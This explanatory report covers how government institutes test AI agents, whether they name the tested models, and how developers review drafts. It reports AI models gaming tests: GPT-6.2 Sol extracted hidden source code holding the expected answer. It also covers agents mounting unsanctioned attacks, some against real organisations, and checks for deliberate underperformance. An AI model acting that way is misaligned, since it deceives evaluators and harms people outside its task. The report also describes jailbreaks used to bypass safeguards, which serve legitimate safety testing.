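# Anonymised models, developer review and withheld details in government AI test reports

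## How government institutes test AI agents and what they publish

Several governments run institutes that test advanced AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. Much of this testing now concerns AI agents. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes an agent as an AI system that can plan a course of action, use tools and carry out tasks. The institutes publish some of their results and withhold others. To interpret the published results, readers need to know how a test runs and who set the terms of the institute's access to the model.

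### The British and American institutes

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. AISI is a directorate of a government ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) it called itself an independent evaluator. It also said that it is not a regulator, does not aim to declare any system "safe", and is not responsible for developers' decisions to release models. It cannot test every model, so it chooses those that seem most likely to have harmful abilities, using the computing power used in training and the expected breadth of access as rough guides. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other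 countries.

The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which agreed in April 2024 to work jointly with the British one. The Commerce Department later replaced it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's announcement, which promised that innovators would no longer face "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed a presidential order of September that told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains. Documents from before that autumn use the name CAISI. The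 centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of abilities relevant to national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, and no permanent leader.

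### An agentic test, step by step

The simplest test of a language model is a list of questions with a marking scheme. In an agentic test, the model uses tools over many steps, usually in a simulated computer environment, and the testers look at what it achieves. AISI described the general procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post it published before changing its name. Zero Energy, a test AISI made public in December 2026, shows the procedure at its most demanding.

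AISI sets many of its tasks as "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent has to find a piece of data (the flag) somewhere in a target computer system. Larger tasks use a cyber range, a simulated network on which an attack takes many stages. One such range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agent started on a machine with a standard set of attack tools and a connection to the network, but without any account in the company's Windows domains. Its goal was to get the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the chief administrator account in the research division. AISI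 had planted no route to the hash and told the agent only the objective.

A language model only produces text, so it needs software called a scaffold to act. AISI describes a scaffold as a set of tools, a prompting procedure and some handling of errors. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. AISI's software for such tests, Inspect, has been free for anyone to use since May 2024. The testers then try to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. They reword prompts, adjust settings, add tools, sometimes train the model further, and try to get round its safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse). They do this on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because tuning and scoring on the same tasks would inflate its score.

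Testers run a model several times because its behaviour usually varies and a single run may not be typical. On Zero Energy, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, a figure that seems most likely to come from a single fast run.

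Scoring is easy when the agent has to find a flag, because software can check whether it did. Open-ended tasks need a grader and a rubric written by a domain expert. The grader is often another language model whose marks the testers have calibrated against human ones. For tasks that are still too hard, AISI suggests partial credit for milestones, so that a failed run still gives some idea of how close the model came. AISI also compares each score with a baseline from human participants or other models.

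The last step is the report, much of which AISI prepares before testing starts. Before the testers receive a model, they document and approve the experiments and write a draft covering the method, baselines, scoring and headline statements they expect to make. AISI likens this to preregistration in science. The practical reason for doing it is that time may be short. A light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, while a full round with human experts can take several weeks, and the model's release date may be close.

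The testers mostly add results and caveats afterwards. Help Net Security lists the caveats for Zero Energy. AISI had the models' safeguards switched off, no human or AI defenders watched the network, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A faulty router setting also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. All of these made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. However, AISI also thought that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could have improved the results, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling". This is compatible with the other caveats, which concern the network's difficulty rather than the models' ability. In a joint exercise with partner institutes, AISI repeated a finding from earlier rounds that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", so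 a success rate means little to a reader who does not know the set-up.

### Access depends on the developer's consent

Anyone can test a released model within the limits that the developer sets for customers, but testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to compel this cooperation, and that only legislation could give it that power.

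The weakness of this arrangement became clear in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI regained access after 17 days. By then, Anthropic had already not supplied it with one important model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee and noted that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

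A model may be missing from AISI's publications because the institute never had access to it. AISI also relies on developers' goodwill for that access, which gives it some reason to keep them content with what it publishes. The second point is an inference from the terms of access, not from any documented case of AISI softening a result.

When developers cooperate, testers can get access that customers do not. In *Early lessons*, AISI asked for a "helpful only" version of each model, which lacks the training to refuse dangerous requests, alongside the version meant for the public. It also wanted to switch the remaining safeguards on and off, train the model further, and see the developer's internal test results. Because the final model often arrives late, AISI was considering doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models. These would be checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved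 during its development, and several checkpoints can carry the same product name. AISI wrote that it was an open scientific question how similar a proxy has to be to the released model. A published score may therefore come from a model that differs slightly from the released one.

In the United States, CAISI signed agreements on similar terms with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards under these agreements.

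A developer can also give testers a model's reasoning traces, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Commercial products often show only a summary of these. The traces help testers tell whether a model was unable to do a task, misunderstood it or declined it. AISI did not include them in its list of requests, so readers have to check each report to see whether the testers had them.

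### The publication statement of February 2024

In its February 2024 statement, AISI said it keeps the details of its methods confidential because revealing them would risk manipulation. It also said it aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information.

The worry about manipulation is that a developer who knew the tasks could train a model on them, deliberately or by letting them slip into its training data, and the score would then measure familiarity with the test. Test builders outside government share this worry. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI says that models "overfit" to widely circulated tests, and that his company therefore withheld the data from a chemistry test it built with the American centre. Test builders call an item they withhold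 for such reasons a private task.

The restrictions on results protect other interests. "Proprietary" information belongs to the developer. National-security information could help an attacker or expose what the state knows. "Sensitive" is the vaguest of the three terms, and could cover both results that embarrass a company and instructions for making a weapon. In that passage, AISI did not define the term or say who makes the selection and by what criteria. It also made no specific commitment by using the word "aim".

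AISI has since become more open about method than the statement suggests. It released Inspect, described its general procedure at length in *Early lessons*, and disclosed the goal, defences and flaws of the range for Zero Energy. Its practice suggests that it now withholds mainly individual tasks, prompts and attack techniques, though AISI has not announced a change of policy in these documents. In the United States, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the government had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it.

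### Three audiences for one result

The first audience for AISI's findings is the government. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists national-security partners, international counterparts and the companies among the recipients. One partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their networks. It helped review the design of Zero Energy, and when the results came out, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, used them to urge organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Anything else the two bodies share must largely be inferred. AISI has written that detailed work on paths to harm often needs highly sensitive information about those paths and the people who might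 follow them. Such information can be shared with officials who have the right clearance, but not with the public.

Developers are the second audience. If time allows, AISI tells them before release which attacks got past the safeguards and which plainly harmful requests the model complied with, so that engineers can fix the faults. But AISI does not tell developers everything. It wants guarantees that they will not log its tests, and it looks for a level of disclosure that lets a company trust the findings without learning the full method. At the time of *Early lessons*, AISI was still working out how to inform developers of findings that touch national security.

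AISI also restricts access among its own staff, by role and on a need-to-know basis. It uses separate code names for each main AI company and each pre-deployment exercise. A model's identity is therefore restricted within the institute well before anyone considers whether to publish it.

The public sees the results last, and only a selected portion of them. On Zero Energy, AISI wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". Given the remark about a floor, this more probably means that the test did not find the models' limit than that AISI kept some results secret, though the wording can be read that way.

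### How results reach the public

Institutes most often publish their test results as a post, a web page with the headline findings. AISI's first technical post appeared in May 2024. A technical report with the set-up, statistics and caveats may accompany the post. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages, and the web summary by NIST (2026) refers readers to the report's appendices for the methods. Both name the model. Z.ai, a Chinese company, had released GLM-5.2 with open weights, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI could test it without the developer's help.

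A trend report pools many tests to show change over time. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on two years of tests. The fourth form is the system card, the developer's own document on a model's tests and risks, issued at release. It sometimes includes a passage on what a government institute found. The developer writes that passage, and it appears alongside the company's own claims about its product.

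A few facts appear elsewhere, such as in de Zoete's letter to Parliament. AISI also reported on its website that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. It then halted its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October 2026 it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Institutes may stop publishing through any of these channels. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on particular AI systems had ceased. The stop was not total, since NIST lists a guidance note on handling incidents under the centre's new name, but general guidance does not show how a particular model performed.

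When an institute plans to publish, it first decides whether to name the model, whether the developer can review the draft and with what rights, and which details are too hazardous to include.

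## Deciding whether to name the tested models

When an institute reports a test, it can name the model, use a label or leave the model unidentified, and AISI has done all three. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, mentions a pre-release test of "a frontier model" but gives no name, label or result. On the same day, AISI published its first technical results, for five models that it identified only by colour. Several of its 2026 reports have product names in their titles. A company choosing a product, a researcher repeating a test or a member of parliament questioning a developer can use a result only if they know which model was tested.

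### Five models identified by colour

AISI called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and described them as large language models "released by major labs" and already in public use. It tested their cyber skills, knowledge of chemistry and biology, ability to work as agents and resistance to misuse.

The cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges. AISI took 83 from a public competition for high-school students and 12 from one for university students, and had experts write another 10, which it kept private. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded in any of three attempts. The most capable models solved more than half of the school-level challenges. At university level, models sometimes reverse-engineered a file but made no progress on other kinds of problem. The models did about as well on the private set, which AISI took as a sign that solutions leaking into training data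 did not explain the results. With only ten private challenges, however, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

The chemistry and biology test had more than 600 private questions. AISI compared the models' answers with those of people who had PhDs or relevant work experience. These experts could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most models did about as well as the experts. Green was marginally weaker, while Yellow gave partial or incomplete answers more often than the experts or the other models. Purple beat the experts at suggesting ideas in advanced biology. An automated grader marked the answers, and it often disagreed with human graders about what counted as partially correct. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.52 between the automated grader and humans, and 0.8 among humans. Yellow's result is therefore less certain than the others,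 because partial answers were a large part of its shortfall.

For the agent tests, AISI sorted tasks by how long a human software engineer would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a problem on a Linux machine, would take an expert less than an hour. Long tasks, such as building a web app, could take four to 20 hours. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the short tasks, and Green completed less than 10%. No model completed a long task, though some reached early milestones.

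AISI then asked the models harmful questions, some from a public set called HarmBench and some that it had written and kept private. Without attempts to bypass their safeguards, most models complied relatively rarely, but Green complied with up to 28% of the private questions. AISI then used simple attacks, such as placing the question inside a prepared prompt. All four models in this test complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* put the range at 90–100%. The attacks did not substantially reduce the accuracy of the models' answers to harmless questions on similar subjects, so a model that complied under attack could probably still answer correctly.

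The table shows what AISI wrote about each colour. It leaves out the cyber challenges because AISI gave each model's scores for them only in a chart.

| Model | Chemistry and biology | Short agent tasks | Long agent tasks | Harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Similar to experts | No result | No result | Tested |
| Purple | Similar to experts, better on some topics | 20–40% | None completed | Tested |
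| Green | Marginally weaker than experts | Under 10% | Contradictory | Tested; up to 28% compliance without an attack |
| Blue | Similar to experts | 20–40% | None completed | Tested |
| Yellow | More partial or incomplete answers | No result | No result | No result |

### What readers cannot learn from the colours

The most obvious gap is the version of each model, since several versions can share one product name. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* pointed out at the time that outsiders knew neither the models' names nor whether AISI had tested the latest versions. AISI's progress report adds only that the tests took place in April 2024. The number of companies is also uncertain, since "five LLMs released by major labs" could include two models from the same developer.

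Readers also cannot tell why some cells in the table are empty. AISI wrote that for some problems it had concentrated on "a subset of the most capable models". This may be why Red and Yellow have no agent results, but it does not obviously explain the inclusion of Green, which was weaker than the experts in chemistry and biology and then did badly on the short tasks. If the models were named, readers could check for practical reasons, such as a model not working well with tools.

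The entry for Green on long tasks is contradictory because AISI's post contradicts itself. AISI first included Green among three models that it evaluated "on both short-horizon and long-horizon tasks", then wrote two sentences later that Green "was not assessed on long-horizon tasks". Both statements were in the post when AISI (2024) published it on 20 May, and both remain in a later copy, to which AISI has added a note about its change of name. According to a footnote, no model fully completed a long task, which is compatible with either statement.

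The discrepancy affects one of the headline findings. AISI concluded that "no current models" could tackle long tasks, but if it never ran Green on them, the evidence comes from two models instead of three. Outsiders could not settle this even if they knew which model Green was. They could find out what Green can do by trying it on similar public tasks, but not whether AISI ran it on the long tasks in April 2024. Green's developer may well know, because AISI shared detailed findings with each developer about its own model.

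AISI does not seem to have used the colours again. The next time it published labelled results, in a joint exercise with other institutes, it used letters, and its later reports on individual models have product names in their titles. So readers cannot identify Green in a later test to see whether its developer reduced the 28% figure.

### Working out which model is which

A label hides a model's identity only if nobody can match the published results to a known product. The difficulty of matching them depends on how many candidates there are and how much of the test an outsider can repeat. The candidates and scores in the following example are invented.

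Suppose eight models from major developers were on the market in April 2024. Red could be any of the eight, Purple any of the remaining seven, and so on, which gives 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 6,720 ways to assign models to the five colours. An outsider then runs all eight on public agent tasks like the ones AISI used. Three complete less than 10%, three complete 20–40%, and two complete more than 40%. Green must be one of the three low scorers. Purple and Blue must be two of the three middle scorers, which gives six possibilities. Red and Yellow, for which AISI gave no agent results, could be any two of the remaining five models, which gives 20. That leaves 3 × 6 × 20 = 360 possible assignments.

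The outsider next asks the three low scorers the HarmBench questions, without any attack. If only one of them complies often, it is probably Green, and 120 assignments remain. AISI's chart of scores on the 83 school-level challenges could help rule out more of these, because anyone can obtain the challenges and AISI's testing software is free.

A developer that recognised its own model from the findings AISI had sent it would begin with 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 840 possibilities instead of 6,720.

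In practice the scores would match less neatly. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the network's first joint exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model on the same questions. Their scores on a set of school mathematics problems at first differed by more than five percentage points, because their software read the answers differently and they let the model write different amounts of text. On a reading test, for which they had deliberately written different prompts, their scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. An outsider who did not know AISI's exact settings could therefore confuse two candidates whose true scores were less than about ten points apart. Developers also withdraw old models, and nobody can test a candidate once it is withdrawn.

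The closest attempt to identify the models seems to be a guess about which ones were not tested. Tech.eu quoted Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, who doubted that AISI had tested either GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra. She was probably right, since the companies announced these systems in mid-May and AISI had run its tests in April. Her guess rules out two candidates but does not identify any of the five models. Nobody appears to have published a fuller attempt, perhaps because few people had reason to spend money testing models that newer ones would soon replace.

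### From colours to product names

AISI began naming the models it tested six months after it published results that identified models only by colour. On 19 November 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on 18 December they published one of OpenAI's o1. Both were pre-deployment tests, so the institutes named the models in the cases where they most needed the developers' cooperation.

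In November 2025 AISI began a longer run of reports that named the tested models, starting with three from Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In spring 2026 AISI published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The results for Zero Energy followed in December.

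AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, still has unlabelled curves and results for a "Model A" and a "Model B", although AISI had named three models a month earlier. Judging by what it has published, AISI tends to use names when it reports on one model, or on several from the same company, and labels when it compares models from many companies. It has not stated this as a rule. Zero Energy fits the pattern, since all three models named there were OpenAI's. The announcement about GPT-5.5 is a partial exception, because it ranks a named model against others it does not name. AISI called GPT-5.5 "one of the strongest models" it had tested on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish.

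The joint exercises of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to which AISI and its counterparts belong, went in the opposite direction, from naming the tested models to withholding their names. For the first exercise, in November 2024, the members named their model as Llama-3.1 405B. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) records that they tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) in the second. All three models have open weights. The third exercise, the first to concentrate on agents, identified its models only by letters. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) dates the results to 17 July 2025.

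### Models A to F in the joint exercise on agents

AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the models as "anonymised". Models A and B acted as agents in tests of fraud and leaking sensitive information, while Models C and D judged their behaviour. Models E and F took the cyber tests. The institutes measured how often A and B behaved safely, for example by refusing to commit fraud. In its best language, Model A passed about 57% of the tasks and Model B about 35%.

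The full evaluation report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes Model A as larger, with closed weights, and Model B as smaller, with open weights. Of the languages tested, Model B's developer supports English, French and Hindi, while Model D's developer supports only English. The report also gives the settings that limited which tokens Model F could generate next, a "top_p" of 0.95 and a "top_k" of 64. Developers often recommend such settings for their models, so a reader could try to identify Model F by looking for a model with matching recommendations.

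Models E and F would be easier to identify than the models labelled by colour in 2024. Their weights are open, and the institutes tested them on two public collections of cyber challenges, so an outsider could download the likely candidates and repeat the tests. The letters therefore offer little secrecy. They may have been meant mainly to discourage readers from treating the results as a contest between products, though the institutes did not put it that way.

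They said that agent testing was a young field and that they wanted to understand its problems more than to measure particular models, but they did not give this focus on method as a reason for using letters either. The focus does not fully explain the letters, because the first two exercises shared it and their reports named the models. A wish to protect access might explain the letters for Models A and C, whose weights are closed, but nobody needed a developer's permission to test E and F.

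The report on this exercise also contains an example of how labels can make a mistake harder to notice. Seah and colleagues examined temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In their detailed results, Model E did worse as the temperature rose and Model F was less sensitive to it. Their key findings reverse this, with Model F declining and Model E "largely unaffected". AISI repeated the reversed version in its summary. The detailed results are more credible because several separate analyses in the report agree on them. In one, Model E's average score on one set of challenges fell by about 39% between the lowest and the highest temperature. Someone probably swapped the two letters when writing the conclusions. If the models had been named, readers who knew the products might have noticed, because they could have checked the findings against their own experience.

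### CAISI's named reports on open-weight models

The American centre, CAISI, named Chinese models from its first tests of them. At the end of September 2025 it published its results on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI compared three versions (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. It listed R1 and its update, R1-0528, separately, a level of detail about versions that AISI's colours lacked. CAISI also named GLM-5.2 in its 2026 assessment.

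Because the weights were open, CAISI did not need DeepSeek's consent to run its tests and had no future access to lose by publishing an unflattering result. AISI relies on the developer for access when it tests an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so publishing an unflattering result could put future access at risk.

Consent cannot be the whole explanation, however, because CAISI also named the American models in the comparison, including two with closed weights, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. Both were on public sale, and the results favoured the American side, so their developers had little reason to object. The purpose of the test also required names. CADE notes that CAISI carried it out under the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for evaluations of foreign AI systems.

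Politicians soon used the result. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, quotes the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who called reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of his department, so the tester's own minister had an interest in one outcome, though this does not make CAISI's measurements wrong. Naming the tested models makes it possible to hold a developer to account, but it also allows a government to use a test against a foreign competitor.

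### Arguments for labels

In May 2024, AISI wrote that "models are anonymised" but gave no reason. The restrictions in its February 2024 statement do not clearly cover the names of five products on public sale either. Outsiders have therefore had to infer most of the case for using labels instead of names.

One likely motive for withholding the models' names is to keep access to them, since AISI relies on developers' goodwill. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned this voluntary arrangement on 17 May 2024, three days before AISI published the results that labelled models by colour. The timing fits this motive, because AISI wrote in its progress report of 20 May that it had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing.

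Later events weaken this argument. AISI named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before the end of the year, and Anthropic and OpenAI continued to give it models. When both companies withheld new models in September 2026, they reportedly did so because the White House asked them to, not because they objected to publicity. Perhaps AISI was right to be cautious in its first year, before it had established these relationships. A developer might also refuse access privately, so the public record cannot rule out that naming models has reduced AISI's access.

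Naming the models also risks ranking them unfairly. AISI used a different attack on each model in May 2024. If it found a better attack for Purple than for Blue, Purple would look less safe even if the two were equally well protected. The models had not all taken the same tests either. If AISI had named them, newspapers would probably have ranked them anyway. Gray Swan, a company that ran a contest with AISI in which people tried to make agents misbehave, published a ranking that named the models. Its top two entries were versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 1.47% and 1.61% successful attacks, a difference that would matter little to most users.

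Anonymous labels do not stop readers from ranking models. AISI's post shows that Green did badly, and the label only stops readers from linking that result to a company. An institute can also publish names with a warning. The Network did this for its second exercise, writing that the tests compared a model's output across languages and that readers should not take them as evidence that a system was safe or fit for release. Journalists can easily leave out such warnings when they report the results. The headline of Ticong's article reduced CAISI's 19 benchmarks to the claim that DeepSeek's models are easier to hack.

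The focus on method is the only one of these considerations that the institutes have put in writing, and they did so to describe the joint exercise on agents, not to explain why they identified models by letter. It is still some reason to omit product names, which may distract readers when the purpose is to learn how temperature or the wording of a prompt affects a score. But lessons about method often depend on the model. Seah and colleagues found that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and warned that this might not hold for more capable models. To judge whether the finding applies to a current product, a tester needs to know how capable Models E and F were, and their names would be the quickest way to find out.

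### Arguments for names

The main argument for naming the tested models is accountability. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced the Trends Report, says that protection against misuse "still varies across companies". Readers who don't know which companies lag behind cannot put pressure on them, and neither can a parliamentary committee unless AISI gives it the names in private.

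AISI could answer that the developers already have its findings and can fix weaknesses without public criticism. It is also not a regulator, and may not see shaming companies as its job. This answer is convincing as long as developers act on what they learn. But if Green's developer had ignored AISI's findings, the public could not have known, because no later result carries the same label.

Buyers have a more practical interest in names, because they cannot act on a warning about a model identified only as "Green". A company that plans to build a customer service agent, for example, would want to avoid a model that answers more than a quarter of a set of harmful questions even without an attack on its safeguards. CAISI addressed such readers when it warned that DeepSeek's shortcomings could pose risks to application developers.

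It is less clear how much naming the models would have helped. The May 2024 results described models as they were in April, and a developer can change a model's safeguards within weeks. A company that builds a product on a model also adds its own filters and instructions, which AISI did not test. Buyers could still have used named results to decide which models to test more carefully themselves, provided that the results came with a version and a date.

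Researchers need to know which models were tested to repeat a test. In May 2024, AISI used 95 public cyber challenges, along with public agent tasks and the HarmBench questions. If it had named the models, other people could have rerun much of the exercise while those versions were still available, and might have found errors. Because AISI identified the models by colour instead, an outsider who gets a different score cannot tell whether AISI made a mistake or tested a different model.

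Naming the model is not enough to make a test repeatable. The institutes got different scores from Llama-3.1 405B, and they resolved the difference on the mathematics problems only after sharing their code and output logs. But they could look for the cause because they knew they had all tested the same model.

An institute could also publish results under labels and name the models later, for instance once the developer has replaced them. By then, the results could do little commercial harm, but researchers could still use them to study how safeguards have changed. AISI does not appear to have released the names behind the five colour labels it used in May 2024.

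## Letting developers read the report before publication

A developer has more reason to want to read a report before publication when the report names its model. This is usually called "review", which can mean anything from pointing out a wrong date to stopping publication. AISI has published little about what a developer may do with a draft. METR, a non-profit that also tests AI agents before release, has been more open and attaches notes about these arrangements to its reports.

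### What a right of review can include

A developer may have the right to correct facts, remove confidential material, approve the text or set the publication date. An agreement can grant any of these without the others.

Corrections can make a report more accurate, because the developer knows things about the model that testers cannot find out. While METR was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it learned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint it was using and that it should ideally rerun its tests. Without this warning, METR might have published scores for a faulty version. But a developer has an obvious reason to point out only the errors that make its model look less safe than it is, and to leave those that make it look safer. Readers can detect this only if the tester publishes a record of changes. METR (2026) came close to doing so when it reviewed part of a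 risk report by Anthropic and published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

A developer's right to remove confidential material protects trade secrets, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and details that could help an attacker. It also makes developers more willing to share such information with testers. The risk is that a company removes the evidence behind an unfavourable conclusion, which then looks poorly supported. A careful tester marks each gap or describes what is missing. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR employee, listed the redactions on the online forum LessWrong. The report left out some details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the redactions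 affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers of the list know roughly what is missing, though they have to trust METR about how much it matters.

A right to approve the text goes much further, because the developer can refuse consent until it is satisfied with the conclusions. Companies can defend this right as a precaution, since testers may not notice that a harmless-looking sentence reveals a secret. But if a developer blocks a report, the public may never learn that it existed, and readers of a published report cannot tell which sentences testers softened to get approval. Even if the developer never refuses consent, testers may leave out findings that they expect it to reject.

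Letting a developer delay publication can protect the public by giving engineers time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. It can also protect sales, because a damaging result does less harm after customers have chosen a product or a newer model has replaced the one tested. Readers can look for such delays if the tester dates each stage of its work. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows that METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November, sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published the final version on 19 November. Five days is a short time for a company to review a draft, so OpenAI does not seem to have held up publication.

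### What AISI has disclosed

In May 2024, AISI gave each developer the findings on its own model. This did not amount to a review of the text, since a company can receive its results without having a say in how AISI describes them. The reviewers AISI mentioned were its own research directors and government experts. It was also setting up an external advisory panel to review future publications.

Comparing the draft AISI writes before testing with the published version would help show what changed after the developer saw the findings. But AISI did not commit in *Early lessons* to publishing its drafts, so outsiders cannot count on being able to compare them.

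The UK government's agreements with developers could also contain terms of review. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) dates from February, and its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) from December. Both begin with general intentions to cooperate. The memorandum it signed with OpenAI in July 2025 has a section on exchanging technical information, under which OpenAI and AISI may set up a new programme for sharing such information and work together on safeguards. This memorandum is voluntary, not legally binding, and "without prejudice to any binding agreements". The last phrase allows for separate contracts, which could contain confidentiality terms, but it does not show that any exist.

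In the United States, no term on the review of drafts seems to have become public from CAISI's agreements of May 2026 either.

AISI does not appear to have published any clause about developers reviewing its reports. A confidential agreement may contain one, but the lack of a public clause is not evidence of a veto. Reports are probably checked for confidential material before publication. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to tools and details of safeguards that were not public. Reports must not reveal these, and the developer is best placed to notice if they do. This is an inference from the access that AISI receives, not a documented practice.

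### OpenAI's right to approve METR's reports

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max opens with a note on independence. METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post" because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR (2026) put the same note on its June 2026 summary of tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

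In a footnote to each, METR explained that it and OpenAI had informally understood this right to mean that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. It was free to publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

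In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's legal right applied mainly to the part that outsiders were least able to repeat. METR estimated that the model could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 40 minutes. Any well-equipped tester can attempt a similar measurement after a model's release, so OpenAI could not have kept that result secret for long. Outsiders would find it harder to repeat METR's check on whether the model had deliberately done badly. For that check, METR examined 81 transcripts in which the model's reasoning was visible. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it had not independently verified, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

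OpenAI nevertheless approved unflattering findings about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The cheating also affected METR's main measurement, the length of tasks the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

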